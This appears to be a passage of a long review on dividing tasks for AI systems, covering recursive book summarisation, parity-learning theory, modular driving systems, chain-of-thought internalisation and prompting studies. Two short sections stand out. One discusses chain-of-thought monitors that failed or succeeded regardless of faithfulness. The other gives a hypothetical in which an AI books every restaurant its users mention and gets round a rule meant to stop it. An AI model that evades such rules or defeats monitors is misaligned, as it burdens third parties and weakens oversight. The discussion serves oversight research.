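The best-known early test with AI is OpenAI's book summariser, described in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021). It used versions of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time. Ordinary software cut each novel into passages, and the model summarised the passages and then summarised those summaries. People trained the model by writing sample summaries and by choosing the better of two. They judged each summary only against the text the model had received. Wu and colleagues estimate that collecting each example from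 people who had to read the whole book would have cost over 50 times as much.

To test the system, two people read each of 40 popular books from 2020, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's out of seven. The best model scored six on a little over 5% of its summaries and five on more than 15%. On average, its summaries were much worse than the human ones, and many read like lists of events. Whole-book summaries got lower ratings than any of the separate tasks behind them, because mistakes at each level carried over to the next.

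In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model had only the passage and summarised it as a proposal of marriage. A person can trace an isolated error like this through the summaries to the original text, much as the participant in the translation discussion suggested. Tracing is less help when a novel contains dozens of hints of growing resentment, each too slight to mention in a chapter summary. The final summary then misses a major theme, even though none of the chapter summaries is bad.

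Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by giving the model summaries of earlier passages with each new one. That helps when a late passage depends on an early one, but not with a clue in a detective story that seems trivial until the last chapter, because the worker who read the clue finished before it mattered. Later models can read a whole novel at once, so they no longer need to divide it to make it fit, though dividing it may still help a person check the summary.

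Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, separated the effect of dividing a question from the effect of hiding the rest of it. They had an Anthropic model answer 1,200 multiple-choice questions in three ways. In the first, it wrote out intermediate reasoning before the answer, called a chain of thought. In the second, it wrote and answered subquestions in a single context. In the third, it answered each subquestion in a fresh context, without seeing the original question.

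| | Chain of thought | Subquestions, one context | Subquestions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers that changed when researchers put mistakes in the reasoning | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Accuracy lost to misleading cues, in percentage points | 11.3 | 16.0 | 3.6 |

Dividing the questions barely reduced accuracy. Nearly all the loss came from the separate contexts, which fits the argument that workers do worse when they don't know the big picture. But the separate contexts also protected best against misleading cues, such as a user suggesting a wrong answer, because a worker who never saw the cue could not follow it. Christiano wanted to keep messages away from workers for a similar reason.

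The middle row concerns faithfulness, meaning whether the written reasoning reflects how the model reaches its answer. If someone corrupts the reasoning and the answer stays the same, the model probably wasn't relying on it. By this measure, the subquestions gave people reasoning that was more worth checking, but this doesn't show that people can check it successfully. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a case in which there was evidence relevant to faithfulness, but a monitor with full information about the task still failed, and another in which a monitor succeeded although nobody had verified that the reasoning was faithful.

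### From good parts to a good whole

Even if people could check every part perfectly, someone or something would still have to combine the parts. In iterated amplification a person does this, at least at first. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can keep doing it as tasks become harder, and propose training a powerful model to divide the tasks and combine the results. A less powerful AI, which developers would regularly retrain on people's current values, would solve and judge each subtask. A separate program would check whether the complete solution was correct.

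The proposal relies on an assumption that Mai and colleagues call part-to-complete generalisation, which is that if the solutions to the subtasks accord with human values, the complete solution will too. In their example of how this can fail, an AI has to book a restaurant for a group of friends. The task has three subtasks: asking a person which restaurants they like, finding one that everybody likes, and booking a table. In a good solution, the AI asks everyone, finds a restaurant they all like and makes one booking. In a bad one, it books a table at every restaurant that anyone mentions and looks for the overlap afterwards. Each subtask is harmless in both versions, but the bad one leaves restaurants with unwanted reservations.

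Mai and colleagues expect the assumption to hold to some extent, because a model might learn what people are trying to achieve when they approve the parts, but they did not test this. They suggest ways to make failure less likely, such as limiting how the model may combine subtasks. In the restaurant example, they would forbid it to put one repeated procedure inside another. This rule blocks the bad solution as they wrote it, but the AI could get round it by collecting everyone's favourites in one list and then booking every restaurant on the list.

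They also suggest not making the subtasks too simple, because simpler subtasks leave more of the difficulty in combining them. Christiano, however, wants subtasks too simple to manipulate a worker, for safety reasons. A designer may have to choose between subtasks that are safe to hand out and a combination that someone can understand.

Recent work on robots gives some evidence about a simpler version of the assumption, one about ability rather than values. *Arm-wise Compositional Generalization in Dual-Arm Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) compared ways of controlling a two-armed robot on new combinations of familiar actions. Two of the systems completed similar shares of the required stages, 44% and 41%, but one finished 22% of the tasks and the other only 6%. On tasks that needed both arms to work in sync, the less successful system could pick up the objects but did not make one arm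 wait for the other, so the arms collided. People who practise simultaneous parts separately have similar trouble coordinating them.

Dividing a skill can still help a robot when the parts come one after another. In *Exploring the Limits of Combinatorial Generalization in Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a robot that received one subtask at a time got further through new sequences of two to five steps than a robot that received the full instruction. Training on full instructions mainly helped with familiar sequences. However, the tests on real robots measured average progress, and the results from the two-armed robots show that robots with similar progress can have very different completion rates.

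A collision is easy to see, but Mai and colleagues are concerned with solutions too complex for the people supervising them to judge, where a bad combination might go unnoticed. They suggest testing the assumption on work that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Non-experts would give feedback on the parts, and experts could then judge whether the whole had turned out as it should.

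## Do neural networks learn a task better when taught its steps?

When people practise a skill in parts, nobody knows for certain what its parts are. Computer scientists can avoid this problem by inventing a task whose steps they know exactly. They can then train one neural network on the final answers alone and another on the steps as well, and compare the two.

A neural network turns an input into an output using many adjustable numbers called weights. The training program calculates the gradient, which is how a small change in each weight would affect the error, and then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This works only if small changes make the answers slightly better or worse. On some tasks, small changes make almost no difference until nearly everything is right.

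### A task with almost no clues

In the parity task, the network has to decide whether a string of bits (zeros and ones) contains an odd number of ones. The string 1011 contains three, so the answer is 1, for odd. The answer for 1010 is 0, for even.

Suppose the network shifts its output towards "odd" whenever the first bit is 1. Of the eight four-bit strings that start with 1, four are odd and four are even, so the change helps on four strings and hurts on the other four, and the effects cancel out. The same happens with any other bit, and with any two or three bits together. Someone who has seen the first three bits, 101, still has to guess, because 1010 is even and 1011 is odd.

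Now suppose the training data also includes the parity after each bit. For 1011, the steps are:

| Bits so far | Previous parity | New bit | New parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 101 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1011 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Each new parity depends on only two bits, the previous parity and the new bit. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they differ. The network has four cases to learn, and the same rule works however long the string is.

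A network could memorise all 16 four-bit strings. A suitable network can learn parity even on long strings if every bit counts toward it. Researchers therefore usually study a harder version, in which only some positions count and the network has to discover which.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, proved how little the gradient helps with this version. A string of *d* bits has 2ᵈ possible sets of positions, and each set gives a different rule. Any two of these rules agree on exactly half of all strings. The researchers calculated how much the gradient varies from one rule to another:

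variance of the gradient ≤ G² / 2ᵈ

Here G is a limit on how sharply the network's output responds to changes in its weights. The denominator is 16 for four bits but more than a billion for 30. With 30 bits, the gradient is almost the same whichever positions matter, so following it barely helps the network find them. In the experiments, a small network did no better than guessing once the strings reached about 30 bits.

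Teaching a network the steps makes its search much smaller. If the answer depends on 16 positions in a 32-bit string, there are about 600 million possible sets of positions. Like the whole task, a two-bit step is hard because no bit is useful alone, but the network only has to find the right pair out of 496.

### A proof that steps can help

Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, gave the first proof that supplying steps can let a neural network learn something it otherwise could not. Their network reads the input, then predicts the result of each step, and finally predicts the answer. For a yes-or-no task of size *d*, where *y* is the correct answer and *ŷ* is the network's, they proved that:

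- with the steps, P(*ŷ* ≠ *y*) < ε after a number of updates that is polynomial in *d* and 1/ε;
- without the steps, P(*ŷ* ≠ *y*) > ½ − ε for any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time.

Here ε is any small error rate, and polynomial means growing like a fixed power, such as *d*² or *d*³, rather than doubling with every extra bit. So a network can learn some tasks almost perfectly from the steps, even though no practical method can do much better than a coin toss on those tasks from the answers alone.

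The first half of the result requires a task that divides into a polynomial number of simple steps, each depending on only a few earlier results. It also requires training data that include the correct result of every step, and a large enough network. The second half depends on standard but unproven assumptions in cryptography or complexity theory. For parity with unknown positions, Wies and colleagues also show, without those assumptions, that ordinary gradient descent needs a number of updates that grows exponentially with *d* if the network is not taught the steps. This does not rule out every variant of gradient descent, since other researchers have found that some can learn parity from a specially constructed starting point.

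During training, the network is given the correct results of earlier steps, but in use it has to rely on its own, so errors can accumulate. Wies and colleagues showed that the chance of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates on the separate steps. If the answer depends on 16 bits and the network combines them in pairs, then combines those results in pairs, and so on, there are 15 steps. With an error rate of 0.1% on each step, the final answer is wrong at most 1.5% of the time.

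The researchers also tried the task on a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. On 32-bit strings, it had learned nothing after more than two million updates when trained on the answers alone, but it learned the task easily when taught the steps.

In principle, the proof covers every function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, because the computer's logic gates supply the steps. But someone has to know the steps to teach them to a network, and nobody knows them for a skill like translation.

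Labels that people can easily provide may still be enough. In another experiment by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, a network looked at a set of small pictures, each containing a line that sloped up or down, and had to work out whether the number of lines sloping one way was even or odd. One version learned only from the final answer. The other also learned the direction of each line, which anyone can see. The second version did better after 2,500 updates than the first did after 20,000. The gap grew with the number of pictures, until the first version made no progress.

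### Examples and computation

A network can fail to learn parity even when it has enough examples. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) uses a general bound in which the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of possible rules. For 30-bit parity, this means a few dozen examples, or a few hundred for high accuracy. A person could find the positions that count by treating the examples as simultaneous equations, but gradient training can't extract this information from them.

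On other tasks, showing the steps can also reduce the number of examples needed. Joshi and colleagues consider a model that applies one fixed rule *T* times. Each application adds a symbol to its text, and the last symbol is the answer. They measure how flexible the possible rules are by their VC dimension, *D*, which is the largest number of inputs for which the rules can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. A learner that sees only the answers may need a number of examples proportional to *D* × *T*, while one that sees the steps needs at most about *D* × log *T*.

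In *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning*, Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran (2026) then proved that when training examples include the steps, the number of examples needed need not grow with the number of steps, *T*. When they include only the answers, the number can grow with *T* at almost any rate, from not at all to linearly, depending on the rules. Without the steps in the examples, going from 10 steps to 1,000 might require 100 times as many examples, or no more than before.

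These results apply when every step uses the same rule, as is roughly true of adding a long column of figures. Joshi and colleagues point out that if each step needs a different rule, the number of examples the learner needs grows in proportion to the number of steps, even when it sees every step. Building a house is closer to this case.

A step can even be harder to learn than the whole task. Hanneke and colleagues mention sets of rules for which the answer is trivial to learn after any even number of steps but impossible to learn after any odd number. If a clerk writes a word that follows no pattern and then always writes "no", a learner can predict the final answer without any examples but can't predict the first word. Such cases are artificial, and Hanneke and colleagues exclude them by assuming that *D* is finite.

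Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, calculated an upper limit on an idealised transformer's error on new examples of parity when every bit counts. The limit grows linearly with the length of the string if the network learns the steps, and exponentially if it does not. This suggests why the steps help, but a high limit does not prove that a network will fail, and suitable networks can learn this version of parity from the answers alone.

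### The case for learning the whole

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), the best-known argument against building human ideas into AI, draws on 70 years of research. Computer chess researchers tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Speech systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more computation. Early vision systems looked for edges and simple shapes that people had chosen in advance, an approach that modern networks no longer use.

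Sutton argues that building in human knowledge helps at first, but that progress then levels off, while general methods keep improving as computation gets cheaper. A list of steps is human knowledge of this kind. If its writer was wrong about how to do the task, or knew only one way, a system that has to follow the list may never find a better way.

Parity is a hard case for this argument. If the computation needed to learn it from answers alone doubles with each extra bit, ten more bits require about a thousand times as much, and the price of computation can't fall fast enough to keep up for long. Sutton's examples are also weaker evidence against steps than they may seem, since a chess program that searches ahead works through a position move by move. Sutton objects to people deciding what a system should know when the system could discover it through search and learning. That is a reason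 to be wary of prescribed steps in tasks that people understand badly, but a weaker reason when the steps are known to be correct, as in arithmetic.

Training a network's layers separately can also fail when nobody knows what each layer should compute. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a network in which no single layer can compute the parity of more than two bits. If the first layer is trained alone on the final answer to a longer parity task, its gradient is exactly zero. When all the layers are trained together, the later layers give the first one a useful gradient, and this succeeded in experiments. The result doesn't count against supplying correct steps, because the first layer had its own target in neither case.

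In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task and receives a reward, either for the final outcome or for each good step. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that learning from outcomes takes no more data than learning from steps, up to factors that are polynomial in the number of steps, so any larger gap in practice would come from poor algorithms. But a polynomial factor can be large. The square of the number of steps, for example, is 10,000 for a 100-step task. The proof also assumes that the training data covers the behaviour the model needs to learn. That assumption fails if the model never happens to try a successful approach, because it then has no outcome reward to learn from. Nor does the proof address the amount of computation needed, which is what makes parity hard.

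A model may also learn to judge steps that nobody has labelled. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a model that writes down its thoughts, then predicts whether a solution is correct, and is rewarded only for the prediction. If the outcome depends closely on whether each step is right, accurate predictions require thoughts that contain information about the steps. This does not hold if the model can guess the outcome from a superficial feature, or if faulty steps often lead to correct answers.

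Teaching a network some steps, but not enough, can make it perform worse. In *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) studied a simplified transformer that learns to fit data by repeatedly correcting an estimate. The model was trained on the first few corrections for each problem, then had to run for longer on new problems. When each problem came with few data points, adding more worked steps to the training data at first made these longer runs worse. The model learned the procedure properly only after many more steps were added.

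Takanami and Pehlevan's theory predicts that, with 96 unknown quantities to estimate and two worked steps per problem, the model needs more than 96 training problems if each has 192 data points, but about 154 if each has only 60. With fewer problems, errors in a long run may add up, or each step may magnify earlier errors so that they grow exponentially. A developer who tested only short runs could easily miss this. These figures come from a much simpler model than a commercial language model, though they found similar behaviour in somewhat more realistic networks.

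### Driving a car

Self-driving cars have long been a test of these arguments. An engineer can build separate modules to detect vehicles, find the lanes, decide what to do and control the wheel, or train one network to turn camera and radar signals directly into steering and acceleration. Dean Pomerleau tried the single-network approach as early as 1989.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, argue for training a system in modules rather than end to end. Both worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and were concerned with showing that a car is safe enough. If the limit is one failure in a billion examples, a system that fails twice as often would still fail only once in every 500 million examples, on average. Just testing an end-to-end system would therefore take an enormous amount of data,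 and they expect training it to take several orders of magnitude more.

With modules, engineers may be able to establish that a failure is rare without ever seeing one. Suppose an accident happens only if several things go wrong together, for instance if the camera misses a car, the radar also misses it, and the car is in a dangerous position. If there are *T* such events, z₁ to z_T, then:

P(accident) ≤ cᵀ × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T)

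The number *c* is an upper limit on how much likelier each event becomes when the earlier ones have happened. If the events are independent, *c* is 1. If three events each have a one-in-a-million probability and *c* is 1.1, the chance of an accident is at most about 1.3 in a billion billion. The engineers need only enough data to measure the one-in-a-million events.

The weak point is *c*. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua argue that a car in a dangerous position is usually close, which makes it easier to detect. But heavy rain or an unusual vehicle might affect the camera and the radar at once. If *c* were 1,000, the same formula would give a limit of only one in a billion. Like Simon's reasoning about nearly decomposable systems, this argument requires that the parts affect one another only weakly. If they don't, a car could look hundreds of millions of times safer than the data justify.

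The calculation also leaves out accidents that happen when every module works correctly. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume these are very rare, and give the example of a tyre exploding. But such accidents also include those caused by information the modules discard. Suppose one module reports every vehicle as a box with a position and a speed. In one scene the driver ahead is waving the car past, and in another the driver is about to pull out. If the boxes are the same in both scenes, a planning module that receives only the boxes has to act the same way in both, and will be wrong in one. More training can't fix this, because the difference is no longer in its input. An end-to-end network can at least learn to use the wave, if its training data contains enough examples.

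Modules that work well separately can also work badly together. If engineers train the planner on the true positions of vehicles, it never trains on the errors of a detector that sometimes loses a car for half a second. A similar problem occurs when a robot learns by imitating people. A small error takes the robot into a situation that the people never got into, where it makes a bigger error. One remedy, called DAgger, lets the robot make errors and has an expert label the right action in the resulting situations.

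Another remedy is to keep the modules but train them together. UniAD, a research system from 2023, has modules for tracking vehicles, mapping the road, predicting movements and planning a route. Training adjusts the earlier modules as well as the planner to reduce errors in the route, and the modules pass on learned features as well as labels. However, engineers can no longer assume that a module will behave as it did when they tested it alone.

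End-to-end robot control has advanced considerably but still has trouble with long tasks. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence*, a November 2026 survey, describes models that turn images and spoken or written instructions into movements. These models can do jobs with several steps in moderately varied conditions if a person is available to help. The survey attributes their failures to small errors that build up over a long task and to having no way to recover from them. It proposes separating planning, execution and checking, but it argues for this as a research programme and does not test it in a controlled comparison. It also covers robots in general, and the results could be different for driving.

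### Learning the steps and then dropping them

A network that needs steps to learn a task may not need them afterwards. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) trained GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million weights, to multiply. At first, the model learned to work out 12 × 34 by writing 48 + 360 and then 408. The researchers then removed the first symbol of the working from the training data and trained the model further, repeating this until it had to go straight from the question to the answer. They call this method stepwise internalization.

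| Correct answers | 4 × 4 digits | 5 × 5 digits | 7 × 7 digits | 9 × 9 digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model writes the steps | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Model trained only on answers | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Model trained on steps, then without them | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |

The last two rows give the most informative comparison because both models answer immediately, so the difference must come from how they learned. On the largest problems, the model that had dropped the steps was also 11 times as fast as the one that wrote them out.

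This is strong evidence against the idea that a skill must be learned whole to be performed whole. Models trained without the steps failed, even though the finished model doesn't need them to perform the task. People also merge chunks as they practise a sequence of movements, but the two processes may not work in the same way.

The method has limits. Removing the steps twice as fast gave worse results, and when multiplying 11-digit numbers the model could not drop all the steps. With some still in place, it got more than 70% right at four times the speed of writing everything out. On school mathematics word problems, a larger model, Mistral 7B, scored 68% when it wrote the steps, 51% after it had learned to drop them and 38% if it had learned only from answers. A third model, Phi-3, scored 74%, 31% and 28% in the same three conditions. So a model could learn to multiply moderately large numbers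 without writing the steps, but writing them still helped a great deal on word problems.

Two groups have since proved that the method can work for parity with unknown positions. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) combine the bits in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and remove one level of steps at a time. They tested this on 30-bit strings in which 16 positions counted. The error jumped each time they removed a level, then quickly fell back, and after four stages the network answered every validation example correctly without writing any steps.

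Huang and colleagues could still find the steps inside the network. Each of its four layers carried out one level of the calculation, attending to the correct two bits for each result. The finished skill therefore had separate parts, although none appeared in the output. But the researchers had designed the network so that each layer was responsible for one level, and a network with more freedom might not separate the levels so neatly.

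In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) gave their networks more freedom. One task resembles starting on a certain day of the week, moving forward several times by different numbers of days, and naming the final day. With 15 to 25 moves, networks that were shown only the final day failed to learn the task, while networks that wrote down every intermediate day learned it easily. Many networks that first learned the intermediate days and then dropped them also succeeded, some with only one layer.

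One layer is too few to go through 25 moves in order, so those networks must combine many moves at once. For a fixed number of weights, widening a network also helped more than adding layers, the opposite of what one would expect if each layer performed one of the original steps. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that the networks learn shortcuts. A network can apparently learn a task in steps and then come to do it more holistically, as Christiano and colleagues thought might happen in iterated amplification.

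The shortcuts were less reliable when the researchers tested the networks on sequences whose totals were unusually high or low compared with those in training. Networks that wrote the steps did almost as well as before, but far fewer of those that had dropped the steps still worked, and performance fell further as the researchers removed more steps. Tsilivis and colleagues compare this with a driver who no longer thinks about the pedals and may be more likely to make a mistake in unfamiliar conditions. Dropping the steps can therefore be worthwhile for a network, but only when new problems resemble the old ones.

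A developer may be able to train one network both to answer directly and to write out every step. In a further experiment, Tsilivis and colleagues mixed examples containing all, some or none of the steps, and included a hint about how long each answer should be. The network could learn to do both without the researchers gradually removing steps from the examples.

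## Do language models answer better when told to work in steps?

People using a language model usually can't retrain it, but they can ask it to write out its working. The simplest way is to tell it to think step by step. The model then writes a chain of thought, choosing the steps itself. A person can also divide the task in the prompt, for example by telling the model to list the idioms in a text, then draft a translation, then correct the draft. Even if a model answers better when it chooses its own steps, it may not answer better when it follows a person's.

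Writing out the steps can help because a model does only a limited amount of calculation for each token. If it has to answer immediately, all the work has to fit within that limit. If it first writes down an intermediate result, that result becomes part of its context, and later calculations can start from it.

The research group EleutherAI tested this on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, using sums such as (2 + (5 − 1) × 8) × 9. Each prompt contained ten examples, either with every step written out or with only the answers. On the simplest sums, GPT-3 got 66% right with the steps and 15% without. Padding the answer-only prompts with blank spaces to the same length did not help, so the benefit came from what the model wrote and not from the extra length. Dividing a problem helps only if the model can do the pieces. On the most deeply nested sums, GPT-3 got most of the steps wrong, so its accuracy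 was only 17% with the steps, compared with 2% without. On harder word problems with five possible answers, it got 22% right with worked examples, barely better than the 20% expected from guessing.

Two methods from 2022 imposed more structure. In least-to-most prompting, the model lists simpler subquestions and answers them in order, with each answer added to the prompt for the next. In decomposed prompting, one prompt splits the task and passes each part to a separate prompt written for that kind of subtask. EleutherAI tried something similar on problems involving functions defined in terms of other functions. GPT-3 first listed the values it needed, found each one with a further query, and then combined them. This raised accuracy from 3% to 22% on the simplest problems, but accuracy was still below 1% on problems with three levels of functions.

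### Where written reasoning helps

Much of the early enthusiasm for chain of thought came from mathematics. Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, looked at whether it helps elsewhere. They searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared chain of thought with direct answers. On average, chain of thought raised scores by 14.2 points on symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or tracing a path through a graph, by 12.3 on mathematics and by 6.9 on logic. The average score on all other tasks was 56.8 with chain of thought and 56.1 without it.

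They found the same pattern when they tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions. Chain of thought raised scores by as much as 66.9 percentage points on school mathematics problems, but made little or no difference on common sense and reading comprehension. It also improved scores on MMLU, an exam covering many academic subjects, but as much as 95% of that improvement came from cases where the question or the model's response contained an equals sign.

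To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. Suppose someone says there were 48 people in a room, which overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and the execution is calculating the answer, 40. The researchers had models write their plans as short programs or logical formulas. The models then answered immediately, worked through the plan in writing, or passed it to ordinary software. For many models and tasks, having a plan accounted for only a small part of the benefit. Working through the plan in writing helped more, and passing it to software usually worked better still.

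Most of the benefit of chain of thought seems to come from keeping track of intermediate results rather than from dividing the task well, and many tasks have no intermediate results worth tracking. However, the study left out decomposed prompting and barely covered long planning tasks, so it doesn't show whether dividing up a week's programming would help.

### Translating in steps

Translation, Wei Dai's example of a skill people have but can't explain, has few intermediate results of this kind. Even so, human translators often study a text, draft a translation and then revise it. In 2024, Briakou and colleagues turned this process into four prompts. The model researches the difficult parts of the text, such as idioms, then writes a draft, improves its fluency and proofreads it. The method achieved the best results to date on a standard translation test. Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025), in *Please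 Translate Again*, questioned whether these results were due to the research step. They compared the method with a much simpler one, in which the model translates the text and is then asked up to three times to translate it again and make it better.

They tested GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 960 English segments and on 221 short documents made by joining segments. The models translated these into Czech, German, French, Hebrew, Japanese, Russian, Ukrainian and Chinese. The table gives average scores on COMET-22, an automatic measure that compares a translation with a professional one. Higher scores are better.

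| | Direct translation | Research, then draft | All four steps | Direct, then "translate again" once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, segments | 83.1 | 83.2 | 84.1 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, segments | 84.4 | 84.1 | 84.3 | 84.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini, documents | 81.7 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, documents | 83.4 | 83.6 | 84.9 | 84.9 |

The research step added little, as the first two columns show. It raised three of the scores by about 0.2 or less and lowered the fourth. Nearly all the improvement came from the later revision, and a model could get that improvement without doing any research. For GPT-4o-mini, a single request to translate again beat the full four-step method on all four automatic measures, with half as many prompts.

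The results for Gemini are less one-sided. On documents, the four-step method did slightly better on every measure. Repeated requests also lowered Gemini's score for translating segments, from 84.4 to 83.5 after three requests.

GPT-4o-mini did use its own research when translating, but the research influenced translations that got worse about as often as those that got better. Wu and colleagues found this by having GPT-4o list the differences between translations made with and without the research step, and count how many the research could explain. They suggest that the research contained errors as well as useful information, and that the errors carried over into the draft.

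The experiment has some weaknesses. No human translators judged the results. The documents were at most 150 words long, although Briakou and colleagues had designed their method mainly for longer texts. The two methods also used different instructions for revising. Nobody tried following the research step with "translate again", which might have beaten both methods.

Still, this is fairly good evidence that these two models gained little from preparing as a human translator would. It doesn't show how dividing a translation among workers affects the result, because the model had the entire text and everything it had already written at every step, so it never had to translate half a sentence without seeing the rest. Asking for another translation doesn't divide the task either, because the model translates the whole text each time.

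### Tasks on which thinking makes people worse

The holistic-learning objection is that working in steps can do harm, not just waste time. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) looked for such harm in language models on six kinds of task where psychologists had found that people do worse when they deliberate or put their thoughts into words. They predicted that chain of thought would hurt models on the three where the human difficulty seemed to come from language itself or a habit of looking for simple rules. On the other three, they thought people did worse because of something models don't share, such as a small working memory.

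In the first task for which they predicted harm, the model saw 15 strings of letters that followed hidden rules and had to decide whether a new string followed them too. People can often do this without being able to say how. The second was adapted from the face experiment, in which describing a robber made witnesses less likely to identify him. The model saw a face and had to find the same person among five pictures, but there was no delay, which is what makes the human version a test of memory.

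The third task used lists of ten vehicles, each belonging to one of two groups. One feature predicted the group 80% of the time, but every vehicle also had a unique colour, so a learner could memorise which colour went with which group. The model guessed each vehicle's group and received the correct answer after each guess. It repeated the list until it got all ten right or had gone through it 15 times.

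Three of the models did all six tasks. Each cell in this table gives the result for a direct answer, then the result with chain of thought.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Harm predicted* | | | |
| Letter strings, correct | 87.5% → 64.4% | 65.9% → 67.7% | 70.7% → 62.7% |
| Faces, correct | 64.0% → 51.2% | 97.8% → 94.8% | 44.0% → 29.6% |
| Vehicles, passes needed | 2.9 → 12.5 | 2.3 → 6.4 | 2.4 → 5.5 |
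| *Harm not predicted* | | | |
| Contradictory statements, correct | 53.2% → 93.9% | 65.2% → 67.5% | 62.7% → 58.8% |
| Tilting glasses, correct | 38% → 40% | 42% → 38% | 42% → 38% |
| Choosing a flat, correct | 80% → 87% | 81% → 95% | 72% → 84% |

The predictions of harm were mostly right. Every model that Liu and colleagues tried on these three tasks did worse with chain of thought, except Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the letter strings, though one of the drops on faces was too small to be reliable. They also tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers). It got 57.7% of a sample of the letter strings right, compared with 94% for GPT-4o answering directly. GPT-4o's own score on that sample fell to 62.5% when it wrote out its reasoning, so the reasoning probably accounts for most of the gap between the two models.

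The other three tasks gave mixed results. People who try to explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. With chain of thought, GPT-4o became much better at noticing it, though its direct answers had been barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. But Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was the best at answering directly, fell from 73.2% to 68.2%. In the glasses task, the model had to work out how much water to put in a second glass so that both would spill at the same angle. People do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words, but chain of thought made no reliable difference to any model. The last task was to choose the best of four flats from 320 statements about them. People tend to choose badly when they deliberate over so much information, whereas a model can look back at all of it. The table shows the easiest choices,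 where the best flat was well ahead. When the flats were more evenly matched, GPT-4o gained nothing from chain of thought. Llama 3.1 70B did far worse with it on all the choices, because it often failed to give an answer.

The letter-string results are the best support for the holistic-learning objection, because the models could apparently use a pattern that they couldn't put into useful words. The vehicle results have a simpler explanation. With chain of thought, GPT-4o got stuck at about eight out of ten, the score it would get by following the 80% rule and ignoring the exceptions. It had the correct answers in its context but didn't use them, because its reasoning had led it to a bad strategy. A prescribed step, such as a prompt telling it to look up each colour, might have fixed the problem.

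Liu and colleagues looked for failures, so their results don't show how common failures are. In a conference poster, they compared their 50 results with 378 from Sprague and colleagues, and found more and larger failures on their own tasks. Psychology seems useful for predicting where chain of thought will do harm, but most tasks are unlike the ones Liu and colleagues tested.

### Reasoning models that think for too long

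All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and reasoning models have since become standard. Their users often have to decide how much the model should reason. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, a January 2026 survey, reports that accuracy often rises with the length of the reasoning and then falls. On trivial problems, reasoning models can write tens or hundreds of times as much as other models for very little benefit.

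*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) describes an explanation from a different Wu and colleagues, that errors accumulate from step to step. In an invented example, a task has four large steps and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. If it can't correct its mistakes, it gets all four right 81% of the time. Dividing the work into eight easier steps, each with a 99% chance of success, raises this to 92%, but with 40 tiny steps at 99.5% each, it falls back to 82%. A stronger model that gets each of the four large steps right 99% of the time already succeeds 96% of the time, so it has less to gain from smaller steps. Wu and colleagues found that the best length of reasoning gets shorter as models become more capable. *The Deterministic Horizon* itself attributes the errors to limits on how much a model can attend to, rather than to the difficulty of the steps.

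The effect of extra reasoning also depends on the kind of question. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of common sense, it helped models work out what a speaker really meant, because they could reconsider an overly literal reading. It made them do worse on some trick questions about physics and wording, where they sometimes replaced a correct first answer with a wrong one.

*To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) found that long reasoning was associated with wrong answers on questions about what other people know or believe. Limiting the length of the reasoning reduced the problem, which suggests that the length itself caused some of the errors, and that the pattern did not arise only because models write more when a question is hard. The models also tended to start from the multiple-choice options and look for a way to justify one of them. Making them work out an answer before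 matching it to the options improved their performance, so a procedure imposed by people did help in this case. It corrected a specific bad habit, whereas the research step in translation was a general imitation of how people work.

These studies used different tasks from Liu and colleagues, and the newest models may no longer have trouble with letter strings or faces.

### Solving problems without writing the steps

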